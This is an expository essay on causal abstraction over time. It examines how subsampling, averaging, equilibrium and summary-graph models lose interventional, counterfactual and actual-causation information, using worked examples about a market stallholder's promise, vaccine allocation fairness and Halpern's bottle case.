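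The original paper swaps β and γ partway through. In its section on the negative result, β is the effect of X on Y and γ is the persistence of Y, as here, but its section on macro-variables reverses them. The paper also contains two errors. It gives the variance of X as 1/(1 − α) at one point, though its later covariance matrix has the correct 1/(1 − α²), which is 4/3 in this example. It also gives the sum of the weights as γ/β in the swapped notation, when it should be γ/(1 − β). Both expressions equal 2 with the numbers used here, so checking the formula against this example wouldn't reveal the mistake.

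### Keeping every k-th step

Suppose Ben writes up his accounts every second day. Substituting each equation into itself once gives

X(t+2) = 0.25X(t) + noise

Y(t+2) = X(t) + 0.25Y(t) + noise.

This two-day model is right about a one-day intervention on a day that Ben records. It predicts that an extra €10 today adds €10 to his savings in two days, as in the table. An intervention on a skipped day has no counterpart in the model.

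The two-day model also gets sustained interventions wrong if "every day" is translated as "every recorded day". If X is fixed at 10 at each recorded step, Y settles where Y = 10 + 0.25Y, which is €13.33 instead of €20. The €13.33 figure would be correct if somebody reset Ben's takings every second day and let them drift back in between.

The skipped days also make the two noise terms correlated, with a covariance of 0.5, because a lucky skipped day raises both takings and savings on the next recorded day. A modeller who takes this correlation for a same-day effect of takings on savings would estimate the effect at 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 and predict that an extra €10 of takings today adds €4 to today's savings, when it actually adds nothing.

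In a model with several variables, skipping steps can add arrows to the causal graph. In an example from *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016), V₃ affects V₂ only through V₁. If the data include only every second step, V₃ seems to affect V₂ directly. An engineer who wanted to control V₂ would conclude that she had to control both V₁ and V₃, when controlling V₁ would have been enough.

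Even careful record-keeping doesn't avoid this problem, because any model with discrete steps leaves out what happens between them. Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, treat discrete-time models as projections of continuous-time systems. They warn that the projection can destroy conditional independencies, invalidate effect estimates and produce a causal structure that doesn't match the continuous one. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, found that both old and new methods for inferring causes from time series are sensitive to the sampling rate and window length.

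Some of the information lost by skipping time steps can be recovered. In *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023) use each variable's value at the next recorded step as a stand-in for its value at a skipped step. This lets them recover the full causal structure without assuming that the equations are linear. The method identifies which variables affect which in general, but not what happened on a particular skipped day.

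### Averaging over windows

An average uses every day's data, but it doesn't distinguish between different ways of reaching the same total. If Ben takes an extra €10 on Monday and his takings are average for the rest of the week, this adds about €19.70 to the sum of his daily savings balances by Sunday. The same €10 on Saturday adds €10, and on Sunday it adds nothing until the next week. All three interventions change the week's average takings by the same amount, so that average has no single effect on the week's average savings.

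Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging is exact for a linear model if every detailed cause has the same total effect on the detailed outcomes. Suppose a gardener waters a bed on seven days, and each litre adds the same amount to the total crop regardless of the day. The average watering then has one definite effect on the average crop per plant. Ben's weekly figures don't meet this condition because the total effect of a euro ranges from 1.97 on Monday to 0 on Sunday.

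Longer windows reduce this problem because less of the effect falls after the window ends. The regression slope of average savings on average takings in the same window shows how quickly the problem shrinks as windows get longer.

| Length of window | Slope |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.67 |
| 2 days | 1.00 |
| 7 days | 1.62 |
| 30 days | 1.92 |
| Limit for very long windows | 2.00 |

The limit is the effect of holding takings permanently at a new level. Janzing and colleagues prove a more general result by splitting X and Y into waves of different frequencies. In the limit, changing X at one frequency affects Y only at that frequency, and each frequency has its own slope. The slope is 2 for a constant level and −2/3 for a pattern that alternates daily, as in the table of interventions. A monthly average therefore gives a good estimate of the effect of a lasting change in Ben's takings but no information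 about the effect of an alternating one.

Averaging can also make causation appear to run both ways. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites Tiao and Wei's 1976 result that when X affects Y with no feedback, aggregated data can show apparent feedback from Y to X. Ben's accounts contain a small effect of this kind. In a regression of the next two-day total of takings on the current two-day totals, the coefficient is 0.42 for takings and −0.05 for savings, although savings never affect takings. For a given total of takings, high savings suggest that most of the money came in on the first day and less on the second, and only the second day's takings carry over directly. With enough data, the savings coefficient would be statistically significant, and someone might advise Ben to spend his savings to sell more.

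As windows get longer, delayed effects start to look instantaneous. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) describes how this can help researchers find the underlying delayed causes. When each data point averages enough steps of a linear process, successive points behave almost like independent draws, so researchers can use methods designed for data without a time order.

A direction in time series may still be real even if it disappears when the data are aggregated. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) calculates how a measure of this direction should change when an analyst adds up successive periods. In one slowly changing system, the measure rises to 1.19 times its original strength with two periods per window, then falls to 0.82 with five and 0.28 with ten. The prediction comes from the model fitted to the unaggregated data, without fitting any more parameters. An analyst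 who finds a weaker result in weekly data can therefore check whether it weakened by the predicted amount.

### Keeping only the equilibrium

A more drastic way to shorten a history is to keep only the state it settles in. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, showed when this produces a causal model. They start from differential equations, which give each variable's rate of change, and set these rates to zero. The system must settle in a state that doesn't depend on where it started, both when left alone and under each permitted intervention. Each intervention holds a variable at a constant value from time zero onward.

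The modeller also has to keep track of which equation belongs to which variable. In a standard model of rabbits and wolves, the rabbit population is steady only if there are no rabbits or there is a particular number of wolves. The condition for a steady rabbit population therefore looks like a formula for wolves. Someone who fixes the number of wolves has to remove the wolves' equation and keep the rabbits' equation. Once the rates of change are set to zero, you can't tell from the equations which one to remove, so Mooij and colleagues label each one.

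Rubenstein and colleagues prove a similar theorem for discrete steps, using their definition of an exact transformation. Write the system as X(t+1) = AX(t) + E, where X is now a list of all the variables and the matrix A contains the effects of each on each. The theorem has three conditions:

- A is a contraction, so each step brings any two states closer together.
- Chance determines E once, and it stays the same at every step.
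- Every intervention holds one or more variables at fixed values at all times.

The map τ sends each history to its limit. The equilibrium value of variable i, written xᵢ*, then satisfies

xᵢ* = ( Σ Aᵢⱼxⱼ* + Eᵢ ) / (1 − Aᵢᵢ),

where the sum covers every other variable j. For Ben, this gives savings = 2 × takings + 2E, with the correct slope of 2. If many stallholders each had constant luck of their own, with independent luck for takings and savings, a regression across their settled accounts would also give 2.

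The contraction condition depends on how we measure distance. Two states that differ by €10 in takings but have the same savings will differ by €5 in takings and €10 in savings a day later. The ordinary distance between them has grown. If we measure savings in units of €4, the matrix is a contraction. Changing the units doesn't affect whether the system settles.

Requiring that the system settles when left alone would not be enough, because an intervention can make it unstable. Beretta gives the example of a pole balanced on a moving cart, whose movements keep the pole upright and the whole system stable. If somebody holds the cart still, the pole falls over. In Beretta's equations, its tilt then grows by a factor of √2 at each step, or 32-fold in ten steps. A weaker intervention, which only pulls the cart towards a fixed position, leaves the system stable up to a strength of about 0.21 in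 the same equations. An equilibrium model built by watching the undisturbed cart would predict a resting position for the pole even when it has none.

The requirement of constant noise excludes Ben's original stall, where luck is new every day. His takings never settle at a value, although their distribution does. Beretta's solution, which he developed with colleagues in *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (2024), replaces each variable with a scaled running sum:

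Z(t) = μ + (1/√t) Σ (X(i) − μ),

where μ is the mean and the sum runs over the first t steps. Dividing by t would make the random variation vanish in the long run, and not dividing would make it grow without limit. Dividing by √t keeps it steady. The limit of Z obeys a timeless causal model with the same graph as the original, and Ben's slope is again 2. The result covers two kinds of lasting intervention, one that adds a constant amount at every step and one that keeps pulling a variable towards a target, as long as the system remains stable. The mean in the formula has to be the mean under the intervention. Otherwise a constant shift would grow with √t.

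Even when a model predicts the equilibrium correctly, the path to it may matter more. Beretta imagines a government that fixes the number of births per year. The population's age structure would take about a century to settle, and the equilibrium model describes only the result. Pension funds and employers would care about the decades before then, and later governments would probably change the policy before the population settled.

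### One-off acts and permanent records

People keep or break promises by what they do on particular days. Ben either hands over €100 on Friday or he doesn't, and nobody holds "Ben pays" at a fixed value for all time. The equilibrium theorem doesn't cover interventions on particular days. Adding them to its list wouldn't help, because in a contraction the effect of any single act fades. An extra €10 in takings on one day adds only 20 cents to Ben's savings ten days later and nothing in the limit, so the equilibrium model could represent the act only as doing nothing.

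Preserving the act by adding a variable that records whether Ben has broken his promise would stop A from being a contraction. After the deadline, this variable equals its previous value every day, so its coefficient in A is 1, and two histories that differ in it stay equally far apart forever. The theorem's conditions therefore rule out both the act by which Ben keeps his promise and any variable that would record it permanently.

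A system with a permanent memory can still settle, but where it settles depends on where it started. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) studies this in a common chemical reaction. An enzyme binds to a substance called the substrate, forming a complex. The complex then breaks up into a product and the free enzyme, which can bind again. New substrate flows in at a constant rate and product flows out. The reaction never uses up the enzyme, so the total of free and bound enzyme stays at its initial value.

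With the reaction rates used in the simulations, an initial total of 1 leads to an equilibrium with 0.64 units of free enzyme and 0.80 of substrate, and an initial total of 2 leads to 1.64 and 0.31. Interventions change which quantities depend on the initial total. If the free enzyme is held at a fixed level, the final amount of substrate no longer depends on the initial total. If the substrate is held fixed instead, the final amount of the complex depends on the initial total, which it didn't do before the intervention.

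Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model with one variable for each of the four substances can represent all this. They consider interventions that fix three of the substances and leave one free. These interventions determine the free substance's equation, and none of the four resulting equations mentions the initial amounts. But without any intervention, the equilibrium does depend on the initial amounts. The four equations together then have many solutions, and the model doesn't contain the information needed to identify the right one.

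Their alternative is a causal constraints model. Each constraint consists of an equation and a list of the interventions under which it holds. For the enzyme, one constraint is

free enzyme + complex = their initial total,

and it holds unless someone intervenes on the free enzyme or the complex. An ordinary structural equation is the special case in which the constraint holds unless someone intervenes on the one variable it determines. Constraints can also describe markets, where supply equals demand unless somebody fixes the price, and physical laws such as the ideal gas law, which hold under every intervention.

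These models can also show that there is no equilibrium. Without intervention, the numbers of rabbits and wolves usually cycle endlessly, and the constraints then have no solution. If an intervention holds the number of wolves too high, the rabbits die out. If it holds the number too low, the rabbits multiply without limit, and again there is no solution. At the threshold between these cases, the rabbit population stays at its initial size, so the equilibrium again depends on the initial conditions.

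Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for any system of differential equations whose solutions are unique. However, the general construction writes a separate constraint for every set of variables that someone might intervene on, which amounts to listing the result of each intervention. For the enzyme, they found a compact version with six constraints by looking for conserved quantities. Causal constraints models also lack the intuitive graphs that make structural causal models easy to read.

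A causal constraints model only partly solves the problem for promises. It can carry the fact that Ben had already broken his promise at the start through to the equilibrium, but its interventions still last for ever, so it can't directly represent Friday's payment. A modeller could stop the daily model on Friday night, record what Ben did, and use that as the initial condition for an equilibrium model of everything afterwards. This works because the only act that matters has a known date. If Ben could make new promises at any time, the modeller would have to restart the model after each one.

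### Dropping the time index

The last method keeps only a graph of which variables affect which, without numbers. Assaad, Devijver and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability of total effects from abstractions of time series causal graphs*, distinguish graphs at several levels of detail. A full-time graph has a separate node for each variable at each moment. A summary graph has one node per variable, and an arrow from X to Y if X affects Y at any delay. An extended summary graph falls between the two, merging all the delays but separating delayed effects from effects within the same time step.

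A window graph, the other common format, shows every variable at each step in a short period, with arrows for effects at each delay. If causal relations stay the same over time and the window covers the longest delay, repeating the window recovers the full-time graph. Ben's window graph has arrows from yesterday's takings to today's takings and savings, and from yesterday's savings to today's savings. His summary graph has an arrow from takings to savings and a loop on each. The summary graph would be the same if takings affected his savings after a week instead of a day.

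In *CausalCompass*, Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven methods for inferring causes from data, of which five return summary graphs and six return window graphs. In more than 110,000 runs on data that violated the methods' assumptions in eight ways, no method was best in every case, though those based on deep learning did best in most. The violations included missing data and hidden common causes. They did not include a mismatch between the sampling interval and the speed of the causes, to which Butler and colleagues found such methods sensitive.

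Assaad and colleagues ask when one of these graphs, together with observed data, is enough to calculate the effect of a one-off intervention. They assume no hidden common causes and causal relations that don't change over time. Under these assumptions, an extended summary graph is always enough. They calculate the effect by comparing days on which the earlier causes of X were the same. For Ben, a regression of tomorrow's savings on today's takings gives a slope of 4/3, which is too high because good days follow good days. Adding yesterday's takings to the regression gives the correct slope of 1.

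If Ben has only a summary graph, further conditions must hold to guarantee that the calculation works. Suppose the graph has arrows in both directions between takings and savings, and Ben wants to know how today's takings affect tomorrow's savings. If he spends savings on stock in the morning, today's savings affect today's takings, and he should adjust for them. If he puts the day's takings into his savings that evening, today's savings are a result of today's takings, and adjusting for them would remove part of the effect. Both cases can have the same summary graph. If Ben knows that nothing acts within a day, this problem doesn't arise, because the summary graph then carries the same information as the extended one.

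A summary graph is better suited to questions about whole series. *Identifying Macro Conditional Independencies and Macro Total Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2024) distinguishes macro effects, which are between whole series, from micro effects, which are between variables at particular times. For macro effects, the do-calculus (the standard rules for deriving the results of interventions from observations) yields only correct answers on a summary graph, and yields every answer the graph allows. The graph can therefore support a claim that Ben's takings over the years affect his savings, without settling what would have happened if he had closed the stall on one particular Friday.

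### Models that keep the date of an intervention

Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, define a temporal structural equation model in which the next value of each variable depends on the previous values of some of the others. An intervention fixes a variable at a particular step and leaves its usual equation in place at every other step. A model of Ben's promise needs variables for the day count, whether he pays, and the promise's status, which changes from "outstanding" to "broken" if the fifth day passes without payment. "Ben pays on Friday" is then an intervention on the payment variable at step five, which none of the equilibrium models could express.

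With finitely many variables, these models can simulate a computer whose memory is a tape of fixed length, and with infinitely many, they can carry out any computation. They therefore have enough memory to include any of the finite automata that track promises.

Gladyshev and colleagues also define what it means for one dated event to cause another. Both must have happened, some change to the first must prevent the second however chance turns out, and no smaller part of the first may be enough. Paying on either Tuesday or Friday would have kept Ben's promise, so if he never pays, this definition counts his failure on Tuesday as a cause of the broken promise just as much as his failure on Friday, which is slightly odd. Blaming the Friday failure in particular requires a further rule about deadlines.

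*Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (2025) treats each equation of an ordinary causal model as acting with a delay, and unrolls the equations into a series of steps. It adds a logic for statements such as "if Ben had paid at step five, the promise would never have been broken", which a computer can check in polynomial time. But the method can't recover timing from a static model built without it. The order of the unrolled steps comes from how somebody wrote the equations, and may not be the order in which things happened.

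A modeller who can't include a variable for every day can choose where to divide the timeline. Boeken and Mooij define time-split systems, which they develop from *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2024). In these systems, a process over one interval and the same process over the next are separate variables. The do-calculus applies to these variables too, so an intervention can affect one interval without fixing what happens in the next. The intervals needn't be equal. For Ana's loan, a division at the end of Friday would leave two long intervals, one in which Ben can still keep his promise and one in which he can't. Weekly averages that run from Wednesday to Tuesday would use many more variables and still merge a payment on Friday with one on Saturday.

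## Testing whether a value survives the coarser model

By the fibre test, V survives τ exactly when it is constant on every fibre. The proof takes two lines, where W is a rule that gives V(h) from τ(h) alone for every history h that can occur:

- If W exists and τ(h) = τ(h′), then V(h) = W(τ(h)) = W(τ(h′)) = V(h′).
- If V is constant on every fibre, let W(c) be the value it takes on the fibre over c. Then V(h) = W(τ(h)).

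A single pair of histories with the same coarse description but different values shows that V doesn't survive. Showing that V does survive is harder, because V must be the same for all possible histories that share a coarse description, including those that arise only under an intervention. For example, a bank that tested its closing balances only on punctual borrowers would find that V was the same for all histories with the same balances, but it wouldn't know whether this held for borrowers who default.

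### Measuring a partial loss

If V fails the test, we can measure how much of it is lost by the spread, Δ, which is the largest difference between two values of V within a single fibre. Someone who reports the midpoint of each fibre's range is never wrong by more than Δ/2, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case error. For Ben's promise and Ana's closing balance, Δ is 1, the largest it can be.

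The spread ignores how often each history occurs. The average variance of V given the coarse description, E[Var(V | τ(h))], accounts for this and is the smallest mean squared error achievable when predicting V from that description. When Ana has her money, Ben has repaid her with probability 0.75, so the variance in that fibre is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. That fibre occurs 80% of the time and the other has zero variance, so the average is 0.15. Without the ledger, the variance of V is 0.24, so the closing balance removes only three-eighths of the uncertainty.

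Like the average of V itself, this figure holds only if nobody intervenes. Under do(R = 0) it falls to 0.

The last measure is regret, the expected value that someone loses by choosing with the coarse model instead of the detailed one. Suppose Ben can either set up a standing order or plant the notes on the stairs. The closing-balance model treats both as do(B = 1), so it gives him no reason to prefer either. If he then plants the notes, the regret is 1.

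The spread limits the regret. Let U(a) be the true expected value of option a, and let Û(a) be its expected score when each coarse description gets the midpoint of its fibre. If the coarse model is exact for the available options, the two differ by at most Δ/2. Write a* for the option that is really best and â for the one with the highest coarse score. Then

U(a*) ≤ Û(a*) + Δ/2 ≤ Û(â) + Δ/2 ≤ U(â) + Δ,

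so the regret is at most Δ.

It can be much smaller than that. If one option's coarse score beats every other's by more than Δ, it really is the best. Suppose V is Ana's final balance in euros, plus 5 if Ben keeps his promise. The spread is 5, and a plan that leaves her €20 better off is the right choice whatever Ben does. A large spread is also harmless if the missing information affects every option equally. On the Monday after the deadline, Ana has her €100 and is choosing between two savings accounts. She can't tell whether Ben kept his promise, but neither account changes what he did on Friday, so the unknown part of V cancels out of the comparison.

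All this depends on which choices are available. If a landlord asks Ana for a reference saying that Ben keeps his word, her decision depends on information the ledger leaves out. Suppose a true reference earns 1 point, a false one loses 1, and declining scores 0. With only the closing balance, she should write it, for an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With the whole history, she would write it only when it was true and average 0.75, so the regret is 0.25. If a false reference loses 5 points instead, she should decline when she has only the closing balance, and the regret rises to 0.75, although V's spread and variance haven't changed. Zero regret also doesn't help Ana if she simply wants to know whether her friend kept his word.

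### Causal accuracy without the value, and the reverse

Whether a coarse model gets interventions right and whether V survives are independent questions, and all four combinations occur.

| Coarse model | Value | Interventions right? | Value survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Ben's repayment and the final balance, drop whether Ana found the notes | Ben repaid by Friday | Yes | Yes |
| Drop whether Ben read Ana's diary | Ben kept his promise not to read it | Yes | No |
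| Replace LDL and HDL with total cholesterol | A patient kept her promise to get her total below 200 | No | Yes |
| Replace LDL and HDL with total cholesterol | A patient kept her promise to get her LDL below 130 | No | No |

The cholesterol model is wrong about heart disease whichever promise the patient made. Total cholesterol is enough to check a promise about the total, but not one about LDL.

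The repayment model in the top row relies on a theorem by Rubenstein and colleagues. If a model has no causal loops, a modeller can remove a variable that nobody intervenes on by substituting its equation into the equations of the variables it affects. After this substitution, B is 1 if Ben repays and a coin flip otherwise. The result is exact even for do(R = 0), which the model that kept only the closing balance could not handle.

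The diary case relies on another of their theorems, about variables that have no effects. Suppose Ana goes away for a weekend, leaving her diary on the desk, and Ben promises not to read it. Let D = 1 if he reads it, which has probability 0.3. If he does, he puts it back exactly as it was, tells nobody, and soon forgets what it said. Nothing later depends on D, so D appears in no other variable's equation. The theorem is that a modeller can drop any such variable and the smaller model will be an exact transformation of the larger one.

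The proof is that τ deletes D from every history, ω deletes D from every intervention, and the remaining equations don't contain D. Removing D therefore leaves the distribution of everything else unchanged under any intervention. For example, forcing Ben to read the diary corresponds to doing nothing in the smaller model.

The promise value is V = 1 − D. Every fibre now contains a history in which Ben read the diary and one in which he didn't, so the spread is 1. If D also shares no causes with the remaining variables, they carry no information about it. The average variance is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the same as for someone who knew nothing about the weekend. The smaller model makes no causal errors, but it retains no information about the value.

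The closing-balance model was exact only for a selected list of interventions, and adding do(R = 0) to the list exposed the problem. For the diary, the theorem holds for every intervention, including those on D, so adding an intervention won't expose the problem. Rubenstein and colleagues correctly say that such simplifications can be made "without losing any causal content concerning the remaining variables", but V depends on a variable that has been removed.

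Dropping a variable without effects is sometimes harmless to V. If a bank's computer prints a default notice that nobody reads, a modeller can drop the notice, because Ben's repayment is still in the model and determines what the notice said. But the theorem applies again after each deletion. Suppose a camera filmed Ben at the desk and nobody ever watches the film. The film has no effects, so the modeller can drop it. The reading affected only the film, so the modeller can then drop the reading. If the promise affected only whether Ben read the diary, the modeller can drop the promise too. Each deletion is exact, but the final model contains no record of the promise.

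"Exact" here means only that the two models agree with each other through τ and ω. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a strict form of abstraction turns a model that correctly predicts the effects of the relevant interventions into one that doesn't. Anyone planning to act on a coarse variable should therefore also check what happens when people do so in practice.

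### Vaccine deliveries and the timing of checks

Ordinary record-keeping can also lose a value, as the contrived case of Ben's weekend with the diary did. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to countries A and B over four months. In the cheaper plan, A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. In the other, each country gets 10,000 a month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under both plans, but early doses can save lives, so the second plan seems fairer.

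Alamdari and colleagues start with a status function, which says how well each party has done up to a given moment. For the vaccines, this is the number of doses each country has received so far. They then define several kinds of fairness, which differ in when somebody looks at it:

- Long-term fairness scores the status at the end only.
- Periodic fairness takes the status every p steps and scores the resulting list.
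- Anytime fairness is periodic fairness with p = 1, so it looks at every step.
- Bounded fairness looks whenever some condition holds, for example each time another million doses have gone out.

Suppose the score is the average gap between the two countries' cumulative doses, with smaller gaps counting as fairer. The table adds two more schedules in which the countries take turns.

| Who gets each month's 20,000 doses | Gap after each month | Average, checked monthly | Average, checked every two months | Checked only at month four |
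|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 20,000; 40,000; 20,000; 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B | 20,000; 0; 20,000; 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, B, A | 20,000; 0; 20,000; 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Half each, every month | 0; 0; 0; 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The monthly and two-monthly checks agree about the first schedule only by coincidence. The two-monthly check detects the worst gap and the final zero but misses the two gaps of 20,000 in between. For the alternating schedules, it misses every gap.

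The fibre test shows how much each record loses. Let V be minus the average monthly gap. Suppose 20,000 doses go out each month, in any split, and both countries end with 40,000. A record of final totals puts all these schedules in one fibre, where the average gap ranges from 0 to 20,000. Recording the totals every two months reduces the largest spread of average gaps within a fibre to 10,000. But if that record shows that A had all 40,000 of its doses by month two, A must have received all of the first two shipments, so the fibre contains a single history and V is known exactly. The same record can therefore preserve a value for some histories but not others.

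Alamdari and colleagues point out that people may also want unfairness to one party at one time to offset unfairness to the other later. They measure this by adding up, over time, how far each party's status is above or below the average. In the schedule A, B, A, B, country A is 10,000 doses above the average after months one and three, for a total of 20,000. In A, B, B, A, it is 10,000 above after month one and 10,000 below after month three, for a total of 0. A record that includes the size of each gap but not which country was ahead is the same for both schedules.

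COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used past deliveries as an input.

Alamdari and colleagues also tested how well learning algorithms find fair policies with different kinds of memory. In one simulation, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8. The server chooses a customer, and the doughnut goes to waste if that customer is absent. Otherwise the reward is

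Σ log(doughnuts the customer has had so far + 1),

added up over the customers, which favours equal shares. In the other simulation, a bank lends to four applicants in two groups over 40 steps. Members of one group start with a 0.5 chance of repaying a loan and members of the other with 0.9, and these chances rise or fall as people repay or default. The reward is minus the difference between the numbers of loans to the two groups, and there is a heavy penalty if the bank makes less than 10% profit.

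Their algorithm, FairQCM, uses the fact that the memory doesn't affect how the world responds. After each real step, it calculates what the reward would have been if the memory had contained different counts, and learns from these imagined steps as well. In the doughnut shop, it used up to 32 imagined steps per real step. Over ten runs of each simulation, it scored higher on fairness than the other learning methods. A recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the past, beat some of the hand-designed memories and stopped wasting doughnuts sooner. Every method met the bank's profit target.

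In each simulation, FairQCM used the same memory as one of its competitors, so its advantage over that competitor came from the extra practice rather than from remembering more. Simulations with five customers and four applicants are weak evidence about real allocation problems, but they illustrate the difference between spread and regret. One competitor in the doughnut shop stored only how many more doughnuts each customer had received than the customer with the fewest. Its memory is the same when everyone has had one doughnut as when everyone has had ten, although the formula gives about 3.5 in the first case and 12.0 in the second. The server loses little, because a sensible rule is to serve whoever at the counter has had the fewest, which requires only the differences. For the bank, the difference between the groups determines the fairness score exactly, so storing only that difference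 loses nothing.

### What would have happened otherwise

What people deserve and whether they are to blame often depend on what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. A list of deliveries doesn't include that information. A coarse model can correctly predict the effect of every intervention and still be wrong about these counterfactuals.

Suppose half of the patients with some disease die if they take a drug, and half die if they don't. Perhaps the drug does nothing, and the same half would die either way. Or perhaps it saves the half who would have died without it and kills the other half. No trial could distinguish these two accounts, because they imply the same death rates with and without the drug. But if a patient takes the drug and dies, then on the first account she would have died anyway, and on the second the drug killed her.

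*Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) gives a general formula for causes and effects with two values each. Let p₀ be the death rate without the drug, p₁ the death rate with it, and λ the share of patients who would die either way. The share whose survival depends on the drug is then

p₀ + p₁ − 2λ.

Trials measure p₀ and p₁ but not λ. When both rates are 0.5, λ can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the drug may determine whether each patient survives, or it may make no difference to any of them. If λ is 0.25, half of those who took the drug and died would have died anyway. A record that omits how each patient would respond puts these deaths in the same fibre as the deaths the drug caused, so a court deciding who deserves compensation can't tell them apart.

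The missing information is how one person's outcomes under different treatments are related. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes this as a coupling across interventions, which a structural causal model specifies but a causal graph and the observed probabilities don't. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) points out that two models with the same equations but different distributions of chance events can make the same predictions about interventions and different predictions about counterfactuals.

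Rubenstein and colleagues left counterfactual reasoning to future work, so an exact transformation, as they define it, doesn't guarantee that counterfactuals are preserved. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives a stronger condition. Its example merges doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg of aspirin into "took aspirin", which is safe if each person would have the same outcome at every dose. Equal cure rates aren't enough, since 300 mg might cure one half of the patients and 600 mg the other half. A patient who still had a headache after 300 mg could then fairly complain about the dose, but the merged model couldn't represent her complaint. Xia and Bareinboim designed their construction to handle counterfactuals in lossy mergers. It matches the probability of each coarse counterfactual to the total probability of the detailed counterfactuals it covers. The resulting probabilities are correct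 but still may not settle a particular patient's case.

### Who brought it about

Knowing what would have happened otherwise may not settle who caused a result, as with the translators who would have covered for each other. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, but people agree that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't.

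Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, in *Causes and Explanations*, to handle such cases. Roughly, an event caused an outcome if four conditions hold:

- Both of them happened.
- With certain other variables held at suitable values, changing the event would have prevented the outcome.
- With those variables held but the event left as it was, the outcome still happens, even if some variables on the way to it return to their actual values.
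- No smaller part of the event meets these conditions.

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, applied this definition to two models of the bottle. The simple model has a single equation, in which the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws. Suzy and Billy play identical roles, so both throws count as causes. The fuller model adds variables for whose rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits an intact bottle if he throws and hers doesn't hit. To show that Billy caused the damage, we must suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. But "Billy's rock hits" was actually false, and if we reset it to false, the bottle survives. Billy's throw therefore fails the third condition, while Suzy's passes.

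The simple model follows from the fuller one by the theorem about variables on which nobody intervenes. It is exact for every intervention on the throws and the bottle, but it gives the wrong answer about whether Billy caused the bottle to break. The same problem arises if Dora and Emil both set out to translate a chapter and the publisher prints Dora's version because she finishes first. The equation "the chapter appears if Dora or Emil translates it" correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on the two translators, but it makes Emil as much a cause of the printed chapter as Dora.

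If Suzy's rock always arrives first, only one detailed history has two throws and a broken bottle. "Billy broke it" is constant on that fibre, so anyone who knows the detailed model can work out the right answer from the coarse record. The mistake comes from applying the definition to the simplified equations, and a modeller can avoid it by calculating V in the detailed model and attaching the results to the coarse descriptions. A separate problem arises if either rock might arrive first. The fibre then contains two histories with different culprits, so even someone who knows the detailed model cannot work out the culprit from the coarse record.

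A better definition of causation can't fix the simple model either. Halpern describes an assassin who decides at the last moment not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard who adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard acts, which is the same "or" equation as in the bottle case. Yet most people think the antidote didn't cause the victim's survival, because there was no poison to neutralise, and they don't think the assassin's restraint did either. In the bottle case, they count one of the two events as a cause. Any rule that uses only the equation and the values of its variables must give matching verdicts in both cases, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

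Adding detail to a model may never settle whether an event is a cause. Halpern proves that a modeller can keep adding variables, without changing any relation among the old ones, so that an event alternates for ever between being a cause and not being one. The proof relies on strange variables, such as a second assassin who might have been there. He then considers a version of the definition that ignores alternatives less normal than what actually happened. Under that version, a single event that isn't a cause in the simple model never becomes one in the fuller model, provided it would be abnormal for the new variables to depart from their equations.

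It follows that, under Halpern's conditions, dropping variables can make an event look like a cause when it wasn't, but can't hide a single event that was. Since a coarse model may wrongly identify Billy as a cause but will still identify Suzy, an investigator can rely on it to rule people out, but should look for more detail before blaming anyone who remains. Halpern admits that his normality assumption is strong. The guarantee also doesn't cover combinations of events, which can change from non-cause to cause and back as variables are added.

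*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests, as a rougher guide, that new variables change a verdict only if they add a new causal path. Splitting Suzy's throw into a wind-up and a release adds no such path, so the verdict stays the same, but the fuller bottle model adds one from her throw through Billy's failure to hit. *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) proposes a stricter standard for comparing models, which also requires them to match on which of their shared variables actually influenced which in a given situation. In their 2018 work on abstraction, Beckers and Halpern still listed actual causation across models as a question to explore.

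Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, proved a result of this kind for finding the causes of failures in control systems. Their algorithm looks for a candidate cause in a small sample of recorded runs. It needs one run in which the candidate occurs and then the failure, and another in which neither occurs. It then merges similar states and checks that, in all comparable runs of the merged system, the failure still follows the candidate. If so, the candidate is also a cause in the original system. The theorem holds only if the algorithm never merges states that lead to different outcomes.

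The published proof negates the final condition incorrectly, but a direct argument works. If a real run violated the condition, its merged counterpart would violate it too, as long as merging preserves the cause, the effect and the comparisons between runs.

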